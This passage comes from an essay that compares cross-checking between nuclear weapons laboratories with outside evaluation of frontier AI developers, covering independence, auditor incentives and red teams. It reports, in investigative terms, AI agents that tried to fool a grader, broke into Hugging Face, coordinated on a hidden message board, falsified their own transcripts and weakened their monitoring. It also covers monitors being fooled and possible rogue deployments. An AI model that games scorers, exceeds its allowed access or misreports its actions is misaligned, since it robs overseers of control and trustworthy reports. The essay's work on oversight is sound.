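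The newest assessment, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), reports that some ageing effects began to appear after 2010. The panel concluded that the plutonium appears to be ageing slowly and that the effects do not cast doubt on present performance. It expects updated assessments for each weapon by 2030. It also cautioned that statistical analyses of historical data can be "difficult, and risky" when the original tests were not designed to look for the effect being studied, and asked for rigorous external review of such analyses. The reassurance of 2006 has held up for today's weapons, but the figures of 85, 100 and 150 years could still be revised.

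Outsiders can check very little of this. The copy of the JASON summary released in July 2026 had its findings blacked out. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Liang, 2026) reports that the NNSA released the summary on 7 August but withheld the full study.

### Advice that nobody followed

A National Academies committee also heard of cases in which reviewers found a problem and recommended a remedy, but the Air Force or Navy did not adopt it. The committee suggested cost, effects on other military systems and different priorities as possible reasons. At Sandia, internal reviewers found a deteriorating part, but the production team did not fully fix it. Someone told the committee that a more rigorous review might have persuaded the team to spend the money.

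The committee considered such reviews worthwhile anyway, because they gave decision-makers options. That seems fair, since a military service may have good reasons to accept a small risk. But Los Alamos and Livermore had general written guidance on handling a review's findings only for major reviews. For other reviews, a decision to accept a risk can be hard to distinguish from a failure to follow up.

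The committee's warning that shared codes and staff moves could erode independence is also more pressing now. In 2015 the National Academies expected that in about a decade no staff would remain with hands-on experience of weapons design and nuclear tests. Reviewers at both laboratories will then have trained only on simulations and the same archive of old tests, so they may miss more of the same errors.

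### The conditions behind the checking, and whether AI has them

The laboratories had a record of past tests, a single government owner, staff with security clearances on both sides, and no sales at stake. AI developers have a partial test record and the beginnings of shared access, but they have no single owner and face commercial pressure.

The weapons laboratories can check a simulation against more than a thousand past explosions, though the pit dispute shows that old tests may be of little use for a new question. AI developers have the advantage of being able to run the actual system as often as they can afford. But a warhead design stays in service for decades, while a new AI model may replace the old one within months and behave differently, as OpenAI's long-running model did. Past results therefore calibrate predictions about the next model only loosely, and separate companies hold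 much of the record internally.

The NNSA oversees and funds both design laboratories, and the law entitles a validation team to the other laboratory's surveillance and test data. AI has more potential peers, since several companies train frontier models, but they have no common owner that could make one open its records to another. A single owner can also push both laboratories towards the same answer, however, which is roughly what Hecker alleged.

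Weapons designers on both sides are cleared to see the same secrets. In AI, outsiders negotiate their access one contract at a time, and even the embedded assessments involve only a few people for a few weeks or months.

Los Alamos and Livermore do not sell warheads, and no funding depends on what their teams find in INWAP. But they have some stake in estimates of pit life, which affect the case for new factories. In 2018 the Department of Energy put the cost of these factories at $7.6 billion or more, and Los Alamos was to house one of the two production sites. An AI developer faces more direct pressure, since an unwelcome finding can delay a product and help a competitor.

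The laboratories have also had time, because plutonium ages slowly enough that they could study and argue about pits for almost thirty years while the weapons stayed in service. An AI developer may replace a model before its assessors settle their disagreements about it.

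## Whether an evaluator can be a technical peer without training frontier models

Los Alamos and Livermore can check each other because they do the same work. The institutes and non-profits that evaluate frontier AI models do not train such models themselves, so it is unclear whether they can act as peers.

The National Academies define peer review as review by experts who are independent of an activity "but who could have carried out that activity". A checker who meets this definition is a technical peer. JASON, the panel that reviewed the estimates of pit life, does not meet it because its members may come from fields other than nuclear weapons. The National Academies call such people outside experts. The laboratories' stricter definition requires external peers to be "actively engaged in equivalent work". A designer who retired years ago, or a researcher who has left an AI developer, might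 meet the first definition but not the second.

### The argument from training experience

Weapons designers learned from nuclear tests how far to trust their own calculations, because some results were "strikingly different from the best predictions then available". AI developers get similar practice when they change a reward or a dataset and see what happens to the model's behaviour. The argument that only a body with this practice can be a peer has three premises:

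1. Some safety predictions depend on what training did to the model.
2. Judging those predictions takes knowledge that people gain only by running large training runs.
3. Developers cannot pass this knowledge on to outsiders, or will not.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives examples of what an evaluator could learn from a training run. Suppose a model learns to behave well during training only because this serves some other goal. One faulty dataset may have taught it this directly, or hundreds of training tasks may each have pushed it slightly in that direction. The faulty dataset is probably easier to fix, but an evaluator who sees only the finished model will struggle to tell the two causes apart.

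What the developer tried during training also matters. If engineers notice alarming reasoning in a model's chain of thought, they may add training examples with more pleasant reasoning. Each repair may be sensible, but after many rounds the process is hard to distinguish from training the model to write reassuring text. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this is acceptable, so the developer's engineers may not have an answer even though they have experience with the problem.

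The first premise is true of only some predictions. Apollo will assess four claims at OpenAI, and one of them, that training gave models no incentive to subvert safeguards, clearly depends on knowledge of training. The other three mostly require skill at testing models, searching records and attacking monitors. The METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving AI model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that this researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, which correspond to a model's chain of thought. METR did not need to train a model to get this useful evidence about monitoring.

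The second premise is partly right. Training experience is not enough by itself, since OpenAI had plenty of it and still could not explain why its agents weakened their own monitoring. It is not always necessary either, since Apollo, which doesn't train frontier models, reported in July 2026 that developers' reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe the grader rewards.

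The third premise depends on what developers are willing to share. Apollo says developers hesitate to open their training runs to outsiders who lack expertise, but outsiders cannot gain that expertise without seeing training runs. It proposes that developers first share old runs, whose secrets are worth less, or the data from between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. Developers could also keep a log of the problems they see during training and how they respond.

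Outside evaluators already learn some things about training by talking to developers. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR learned from four companies how their models were built. The companies said they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible, and METR used this to argue that monitoring the reasoning was likely to work. Someone who had trained such models might have thought to ask whether the companies had trained on tidy reasoning written by earlier models, which could unintentionally make the new models' reasoning look legible too.

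### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's best-known attempt to explain a model's behaviour followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. About 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, which the designers had not intended. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others.

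OpenAI was slow to realise what its agents had done. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. It did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

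OpenAI then brought in two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agreed to seven questions about the agents' behaviour and initially planned a two-day visit to its premises. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, the full records of individual agents' reasoning and actions, and asked for more. By the end of the visit they had about 285, along with 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up.

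On a second visit, the investigators tried to trace messages on the board back to the agents that had written them. Most of those agents were missing from the transcripts the investigators had. OpenAI repeated the analysis and found that the set covered only about 30% of the agents' activity. It invited the investigators back for a third visit, bringing the total to six days, and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. They matched 99 of 100 randomly sampled messages to agents in the new set, and estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

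The investigators learned only from the larger set that some agents had falsified their own transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, although every case they saw was a small test.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators could read only selected parts. They had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol review the rest, using about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent description, and the reviewing agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and although the investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, they were not confident that they would have spotted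 them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that the method would fail catastrophically if the models were scheming together.

### What the agents were after

About 1,200 agents found the message board, which they had built from directory names in a shared store of software packages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face.

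The first message came from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible and wanted ideas. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool this scorer. When one agent found login credentials for Hugging Face, others saw a chance to learn how the scorer worked.

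Wijk and colleagues had an AI classifier examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and judged this the main motive for about 60. It judged that about 30 were mainly after solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap. By these labels, locking up the answers would not have removed the main motive, whereas The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarised OpenAI's first account as an attempt to steal solutions.

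OpenAI did not use a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Many of them recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

The investigators could not establish why the models behaved like this. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM. OpenAI deactivated HPIM after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

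According to the report, one OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why the agents took orders from strangers on a message board. Several researchers said that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. People who train models learn about routine failures like these through their work, and in this case outsiders learned some of it by asking.

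### What a peer could have added

The right remedy for a model's misbehavior depends on the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code used to oversee it. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make a program run faster, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape oversight, it would find a way around the filter.

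METR had published a proposal for investigating such causes before it began work at OpenAI. The August investigation met only part of it:

| What METR's proposal asks for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Sol, but not HPIM |
| Complete records of the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
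| A search of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data, to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI never let METR try to find the cause, so the investigation is weak evidence that METR lacked the competence to find it. A rival frontier developer in METR's place would have faced the same restrictions.

A peer with its own training runs could still have run the last experiment on its own model, which METR could not do. It could train two copies of the model, leave the collaboration exercises out of one copy's training, and give both copies the same impossible tasks and a shared package store. If both set up message boards equally often, the collaboration exercises would be an unlikely cause. If only the copy trained with the exercises did so, the researcher's remark would become an important lead. The result would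 apply directly only to the peer's model, since OpenAI's training may differ in ways that matter, but it would give outsiders something specific to ask OpenAI to check.

The agents worked hard to falsify their recorded actions but showed no sign of trying to disguise their chains of thought, which a scorer with the full transcript could also read. Wijk and colleagues guessed that this might be a side effect of OpenAI's policy of trying not to train on chains of thought, or that the agents might have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper. A developer with different training practices might help explain the behavior by running the same tasks to see whether its own models behaved similarly.

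An outsider could also design the retraining experiment and ask OpenAI to run it. This would test the right model without the expense of a second frontier laboratory. The outsider would have to trust OpenAI to run the experiment faithfully, although access to the training logs would make that easier to check.

### Substitutes for a frontier training run

Open-weight models, whose numerical settings anyone can download, let evaluators practise on a smaller scale. An evaluator can train one further with a flawed reward and watch what it learns. The best of these models trail the leading closed ones by some months, so a behaviour that first appears in something like HPIM may not show up in them in time to be useful. Downloading a model also doesn't provide its training history, and further training can take specialised infrastructure, as OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment did.

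Evaluators can hire people who have worked at developers. Benton announced a move from Anthropic to METR in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that Josh Engels was also moving into independent safety research. Recruits like these know what questions to ask and can recognize an evasive answer. But they no longer see new training runs, and training methods change quickly, so an evaluator would need to keep hiring people who had recently left developers.

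Money is less of an obstacle than it was. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Simplify, a jobs site, compares this with $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc* puts METR's 2025 operating budget at about $8.2 million. The new money could pay for many more researchers and experiments on open-weight models, but not for a programme to train frontier models.

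METR has a lot of computing power for running other people's models. In March 2026 thieves stole one of its access keys and over three weeks used up credits worth about $600,000, or roughly 7% of that 2025 budget. METR (2026) says it was slow to notice partly because its own experiments use so much computing and partly because a developer had given it the credits for free. Such credits pay for querying a finished model, so they are little help in finding out how training produced it.

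Deeper access to training would also make evaluators more attractive targets for attackers. In May 2026, attackers probed METR's systems, possibly looking for access to frontier models. METR found no sign that they had obtained anything private, but it hired a security lead and planned to add a full-time security engineer. An evaluator with its own frontier model would have to protect it as carefully as a developer does.

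A publicly owned laboratory that trained its own frontier models would be the closest equivalent to Livermore. Its staff would meet even the stricter definition of a peer, and it would have nothing to sell. But even Livermore began with failures, although it had experienced physicists. A public AI laboratory would have to recruit from developers and keep spending enough to stay near the frontier, and it would be one more organisation building systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. A more modest version could be a public computing centre where evaluators retrain open-weight models and repeat disputed experiments. That seems a better first step, because it would give evaluators some practical experience of training without creating another frontier developer.

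### The case for checkers who do not train

Some people without a developer's experience notice things that developers miss, like the British reviewer who found the error in Sandia's safety signal. Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. In 2025 METR used simple methods to search models' chains of thought for cheating, and its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) says the models cheated despite knowing it went against users' intentions. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, traced a rise in evaluation awareness from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning.

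Whether an outside evaluator can be a technical peer may depend as much on incentives as on talent. Apollo Research argues that developers look hard for failures that make a product worse. Misbehaviour that a model hides well does not make the product worse in this way, so a rushed safety team has little commercial reason to look for it. Even the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says that outsiders can bring "fresh perspectives" to systems that internal teams know deeply.

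Outsiders can also compare several developers. METR's Frontier Risk Report drew on internal models and private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It thought they could not hide a large one from an active investigation. Each developer could have reached a similar conclusion about its own agents, but would have had difficulty getting evidence about other developers' agents.

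The four companies would probably have shared much less with a competitor. Apollo distinguishes between secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, and secrets that fit into a sentence, such as a detail of a training method. A developer can protect the first kind by having outsiders work on its own computers and limiting how much they take away. That does not work for the second kind, because outsiders remember what they learn. An evaluator that trained frontier models could use such a detail in its next model, perhaps without meaning to.

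A competitor with enough raw chains of thought could train its own model to imitate the original. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues work with about 1,300 transcripts that contained them, but it would have had a good commercial reason to refuse the same request from a laboratory training a rival model.

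## What independence from the developer requires

The people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in did not work for OpenAI, but they had to agree on their questions with the company. OpenAI also supplied the transcripts and the credits for the AI agents that read most of them. Because a group can be independent in some ways but not others, it helps to define the four kinds of independence separately.

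### Money, command, evidence and method

| Independence of | What it requires | Someone who has this kind and no other |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Neither the checker nor its staff stand to gain or lose income through the developer | A volunteer who answers the developer's questions by running the developer's tests on the developer's data |
| Command | The developer cannot choose the questions or the people, or stop the work | A court-appointed monitor whose fees the company pays, and who relies on the company's records and calculations |
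| Evidence | The checker can get facts that the developer did not produce or select | A contractor whom OpenAI pays and directs, using OpenAI's tools to read Hugging Face's own server logs |
| Method | The checker chooses its own tests, tools and assumptions | A consultant whom the developer pays and directs, applying the consultant's own tools to records the developer picked |

Most real checkers are independent in some ways but not in others. Livermore's team for the W76 warhead does not depend on Los Alamos for funding and runs its own codes, but the Los Alamos director picks the issues it examines, and both laboratories rely on the same past tests.

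A checker who depends on the developer for money is tempted to soften findings, and if the developer directs the checker's work, some questions may never come up. Even an honest checker may repeat the developer's mistakes when relying on the developer's evidence or methods. Conflict-of-interest rules deal mostly with money, so they do little to prevent such errors.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as a property of the whole arrangement, including who controls the computing, data, funding and model access. One example is Kenya's part in a joint government exercise to test AI agents. Kenya had access to the models only through the exercise, and the public record does not show how long that access would last or on what terms Kenya could renew it. Even if Kenya's evaluators had no conflict of interest, they might have been unable to continue the work on their own.

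### Hard cases

The director of Los Alamos appoints the red team that challenges the director's own assessment, and the team reports to the director. Some members come from the other two laboratories, so their careers do not depend on that director. But the team cannot gather its own data, so it has some financial independence and much less of the other kinds. The director must by law summarise the team's findings for the president, which partly compensates for this. Transluce has a comparable safeguard in its pilot at OpenAI: it can take a dispute directly to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

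Transluce is also an unpaid evaluator, and its staff will work for six weeks on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. Charnock and colleagues list managed devices, escorted access and activity logs among the reasonable security measures for such work, but warn that too much control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine its independence. A developer that can see which files an evaluator opens may be able to guess the finding before the evaluator writes it down.

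Working unpaid also does not remove every incentive to please the developer. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they have not settled the details, so OpenAI still has something Transluce wants.

OpenAI must also approve the embedded staff, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These concerns are legitimate, since someone with a job waiting at a rival could take secrets there. The weapons laboratories' reviewers need clearances too, but the government grants them, not the laboratory under review. A developer that does its own vetting could reject its most awkward critic and call this a security decision. Transluce has promised to report which access requests OpenAI declines. A similar record of rejected staff would make such misuse easier to spot, or an outside body could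 do the vetting instead.

Goodfire comes closest to a firm that both works for a developer and assesses it. It will use its platform on OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a possible future sale would still give it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. OpenAI's rival Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025 (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*).

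A public assurance from Goodfire that OpenAI's models are safe should carry less weight than one from a body without these ties, even if Goodfire is an excellent adviser. The conflict would be worst for a firm that sold a developer a monitoring system and then assessed that system, because it would have a commercial reason to find its own product sound.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best experiment on auditors' incentives concerned pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

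The economists worked with the regulator for two years on a sample of 473 plants. They randomly placed about half of the plants under a new system, which differed from the old one in several ways:

- Auditors no longer competed for a plant's business, because the experiment assigned them to plants at random.
- A central pool paid them a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers measured the same pollutants again at a random sample of plants, a procedure called a back-check.
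- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

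Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. But because the experiment introduced the reforms together, it cannot show how much each contributed.

A simple inequality captures the logic. Let *V* be the value of the future work that an honest but unwelcome report would cost an auditor, *q* the chance that someone detects a false report, and *L* the auditor's loss if that happens. A purely self-interested auditor will lie when

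*V* > *q* × *L*.

If *V* is 100 and *L* is 500, lying is worthwhile unless the chance of detection, *q*, is at least 20%. Random assignment and the central pool greatly reduced *V*, and back-checks raised *q*.

### What carries over to AI

The lesson about who selects the auditor applies well to AI evaluation. OpenAI picked the four organisations in its pilot, and a developer that picks its assessors can favour those it finds agreeable. For AI evaluators, though, *V* includes more than fees. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies supply access and tokens. A central funding pool could pay METR's salaries, but it could not give METR access to the next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators may soften their conclusions to protect future access.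 A legal right to access would reduce that pressure more than another source of money would.

Back-checks apply only partly to AI evaluation. In Gujarat an engineer could return to the same chimney and take another reading. A second evaluator can likewise rerun a test on a saved checkpoint, and any AI scheme would benefit from including this. But nobody can measure how a model will behave in conditions that have not yet occurred. Rerunning the test would expose a misreported score, but it might not reveal that the first evaluator asked too narrow a question or played down an awkward result. I expect these faults to be more common among AI evaluators than inventing numbers.

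Random assignment also works best when one auditor can replace another. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI at specialised non-profits and government institutes. With so few people, a lottery could easily assign biosecurity specialists to examine a monitoring system. It would be more practical to draw lots within each speciality, or only to choose who repeats the work.

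The audits in Gujarat were also compulsory, and the regulator could punish polluters. Most evaluations of frontier models are voluntary, so a developer assigned a strict evaluator could withdraw. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Such a body would resemble Gujarat's central pool, but developers would still need a reason to give its evaluators access.

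### The rules evaluators have written

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators, issued the AEF-1 standard in December 2025. Transluce says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the forum, so the evaluators are largely writing their own rules. Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and payment must not depend on the results. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods, and they must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose relevant conflicts.

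Bak-Coleman argues that the standard has large gaps. Its checklist covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, but not those who left recently or are discussing a job. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, counts interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives the example of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR appears to have disclosed the talks itself, since Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures in its report. That suggests METR disclosed more than the checklist required, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same answer without mentioning the talks.

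AEF-1 also bars the developer under assessment from controlling the evaluator. It does not expressly bar control by that developer's competitors, though the evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's ownership stake. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, is stricter and states that no frontier developer should own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it. The letter also calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering finding.

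Evaluators disagree about whether developers should pay them. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally charges its clients a fair market price. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Payment from developers lets the field grow without relying on donors, but it gives evaluators a financial interest in winning the next contract.

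Donations can also tie an evaluator to a developer. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of it was unrestricted, and none came from the companies themselves. Brundage and colleagues note that people in other industries often become concerned when one client provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. Donations from many individuals threaten independence less than fees from one client, but Transluce is now assessing OpenAI after receiving almost a third of its 2025 revenue from employees of OpenAI's main rival.

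Transluce deserves credit for publishing these figures, because they let readers discount its findings if they wish. But the policy counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so the 32% would exclude someone who had left Anthropic a month earlier and still owned its shares. Transluce does bar staff from evaluating a developer in which they, a spouse or a dependant have a significant financial interest.

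Transluce's announced terms for the OpenAI pilot do not require a cooling-off period, which is a minimum gap before someone moves between a developer and its evaluator. Without one, an assessor could finish a report on OpenAI and start work there the following week. METR's terms give it more control over its work because it will set its own priorities, but only within the training run and access it has agreed with OpenAI.

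### Proposals for auditing

Brundage and colleagues want to turn these voluntary evaluations into audits, in which outsiders verify a developer's safety claims using non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and at level 4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Many of the paper's more than 40 co-authors work at organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have some stake in the demand for audits.

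Their main safeguards for independence are:

- Lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company, and everyone else on the audit discloses theirs.
- Audit firms keep audits strictly separate from consulting, and avoid depending on one client for much of their income.
- Cooling-off periods apply to people moving in either direction.
- Standard contracts make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor.
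- A non-profit "auditor of auditors" can revoke a firm's accreditation.

Under the proposals, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, if a company refuses access without a good reason. This would discourage companies from withholding evidence. Auditors should also define their own measures of success instead of confirming those the company has chosen.

How to pay auditors remains unsettled. Brundage and colleagues consider insurers, funds run by regulators, levies on the industry and payments from large business customers. They recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. Insurers look attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but their losses stop at the policy limit, so they have much less reason to care about a catastrophe far above it. A levy run by a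 regulator seems better suited to the largest risks, provided the regulator also chooses the auditors.

### What closeness buys, and what it costs

Some loss of independence may be worth accepting to gain knowledge. METR's work at Anthropic uncovered a monitoring flaw that an outsider would have struggled to find, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators without the necessary access may achieve little. Much of the relevant expertise also belongs to people who have worked for developers and still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all these people could leave too few qualified auditors. They suggest giving recent employees a narrow technical task under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

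An evaluator gives up some independence in exchange for access to a developer's records, systems and engineers, but it doesn't have to accept the developer's money or let the developer choose its staff. American law gives a validation team at one weapons laboratory access to the other's test data without making the team that laboratory's contractor. An AI developer could likewise open its records to evaluators whom somebody else pays and selects.

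Familiarity is harder to avoid. People who spend months alongside a team may come to share its assumptions, and they may be reluctant to embarrass colleagues who have helped them. Deep access also gives an evaluator more to lose if the developer can decline to renew it. An evaluator could limit these effects by having the people inside gather the evidence and colleagues who have never worked with the developer interpret it.

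## Challenge, cooperation and the settling of disagreements

An independent checker can redo the work, attack it or try to do better. The weapons laboratories have used all three methods, and each method reveals different errors.

In the earlier example, a weapon works only if some quantity reaches 100, and one laboratory predicts 120. In an independent recalculation, a second team works out its own figure before it sees the first one. If it got 105, both teams would look for the reason for the difference. The order matters because a team that already knows the answer is supposed to be 120 will tend to stop looking for bugs once its own figure comes close. Recalculation takes a lot of work, and it doesn't help if both teams are wrong about what the weapon needs.

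A red team might instead ask where the threshold of 100 came from, and whether it still holds for a forty-year-old weapon. Assigned opposition is good at finding unstated assumptions, missing scenarios and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. It takes less work than recalculation but can miss a mistake in the calculation.

In a contest, both laboratories might try to design a replacement that reaches 150. Contests produce better options and give each team a strong motive to find faults in the other's design, but also a motive to hide faults in its own. During the Cold War, a nuclear test could expose the hidden faults.

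### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

The laboratories later held a design contest without nuclear tests. According to the Arms Control Association, the contest grew out of a 2004 decision by Congress to spend $9 million on ways to make existing warheads last longer. That effort soon became a plan for new warheads that were supposed to be safer, more reliable and easier to maintain. Los Alamos and Livermore, each working with a branch of Sandia, submitted competing designs for the first new warhead in early 2006.

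The contest motivated people. The Los Angeles Times' *Rival U.S. Labs in Arms Race to Build Safer Nuclear Bomb* quoted Joseph Martz, who led the Los Alamos team, as saying staff worked nights and weekends and had to be told to go home. Livermore was running supercomputer simulations around the clock.

As part of the selection, each team criticised the other's design in a large meeting. The audience included both teams' managers and staff from the Defense Department and the NNSA, the bodies that would choose the winner. The National Academies found that this substantively improved both designs. But the teams had no chance to exchange and answer criticisms privately first. Hearing the criticisms for the first time in front of the customers, early in the work, left bad feeling between the laboratories and a mistrust of the NNSA that persisted in 2015.

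Physics Today's *Future of US nuclear weapons a tangle of visions, science, and money* (2007) reported that the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Defense Department and the NNSA, was leaning towards a hybrid of the two designs. In March 2007, however, the NNSA chose Livermore's. Physics Today's *LLNL gets RRW* (2007) quoted the agency's acting head, Thomas D'Agostino, who said the design had "a robust test pedigree" and was closer to past test data. That criterion is sensible when nobody can run a new test, but it favours the design that departs least from old ones, which may not be the one that stood up best to criticism.

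At that point the NNSA planned to produce the first deployable warhead between 2012 and 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). Congress cancelled the programme before either team had built a prototype, so there was no physical result to show that Los Alamos had deserved to lose, and Livermore never found out whether its design was practical to make.

By contrast, the laboratory directors say INWAP succeeds partly because nobody loses. They may be right, though directors would also find such a process more comfortable. INWAP also has no audience of customers, so the resentment over the warhead could have come as much from having such an audience as from the contest itself.

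The National Academies still wanted design competitions, as did senior staff at both laboratories. But the Academies recommended that the NNSA publish its requirements and selection criteria before work starts, and that the competitors answer each other's technical criticisms before anyone outside the NNSA sees the results. The Academies expected these changes to cost nothing.

### Real dissent and assigned dissent

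Red teams depend on people arguing well for positions they have been assigned. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that this works as well as real disagreement. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared the two in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). In some discussion groups, one member argued for a minority view and the others thought the member was sincere. In other groups, everyone knew the member was playing devil's advocate. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of three versions of the devil's advocate. In a related experiment, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more arguments for what they already believed.

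One explanation is that people assume an assigned critic doesn't mean the criticism, so they answer it without reconsidering their own view. These discussions were short, however, and very different from the work of a technical red team. If a reviewer points out a wrong sign in an equation, it hardly matters whether the reviewer is sincere. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on expert advice alone. Assigned opposition is probably better than none, and it should work better still if the red team is chosen from people who already doubt the claim.

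### Adversarial collaboration

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who actually disagree design a study together, agree beforehand on what would count as evidence, and publish the result jointly, often with a neutral arbiter. This doesn't always produce agreement. Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig ran experiments on errors in judging probabilities, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and still interpreted the results differently.

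A later attempt went better. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Mellers. *Income and Emotional Well-being* (2023) found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth of people. Kahneman's original questions detected unhappiness well but were poor at telling happy people apart, which made the levelling off look general. The collaboration could settle the matter because the data already existed and the two views implied different patterns in it.

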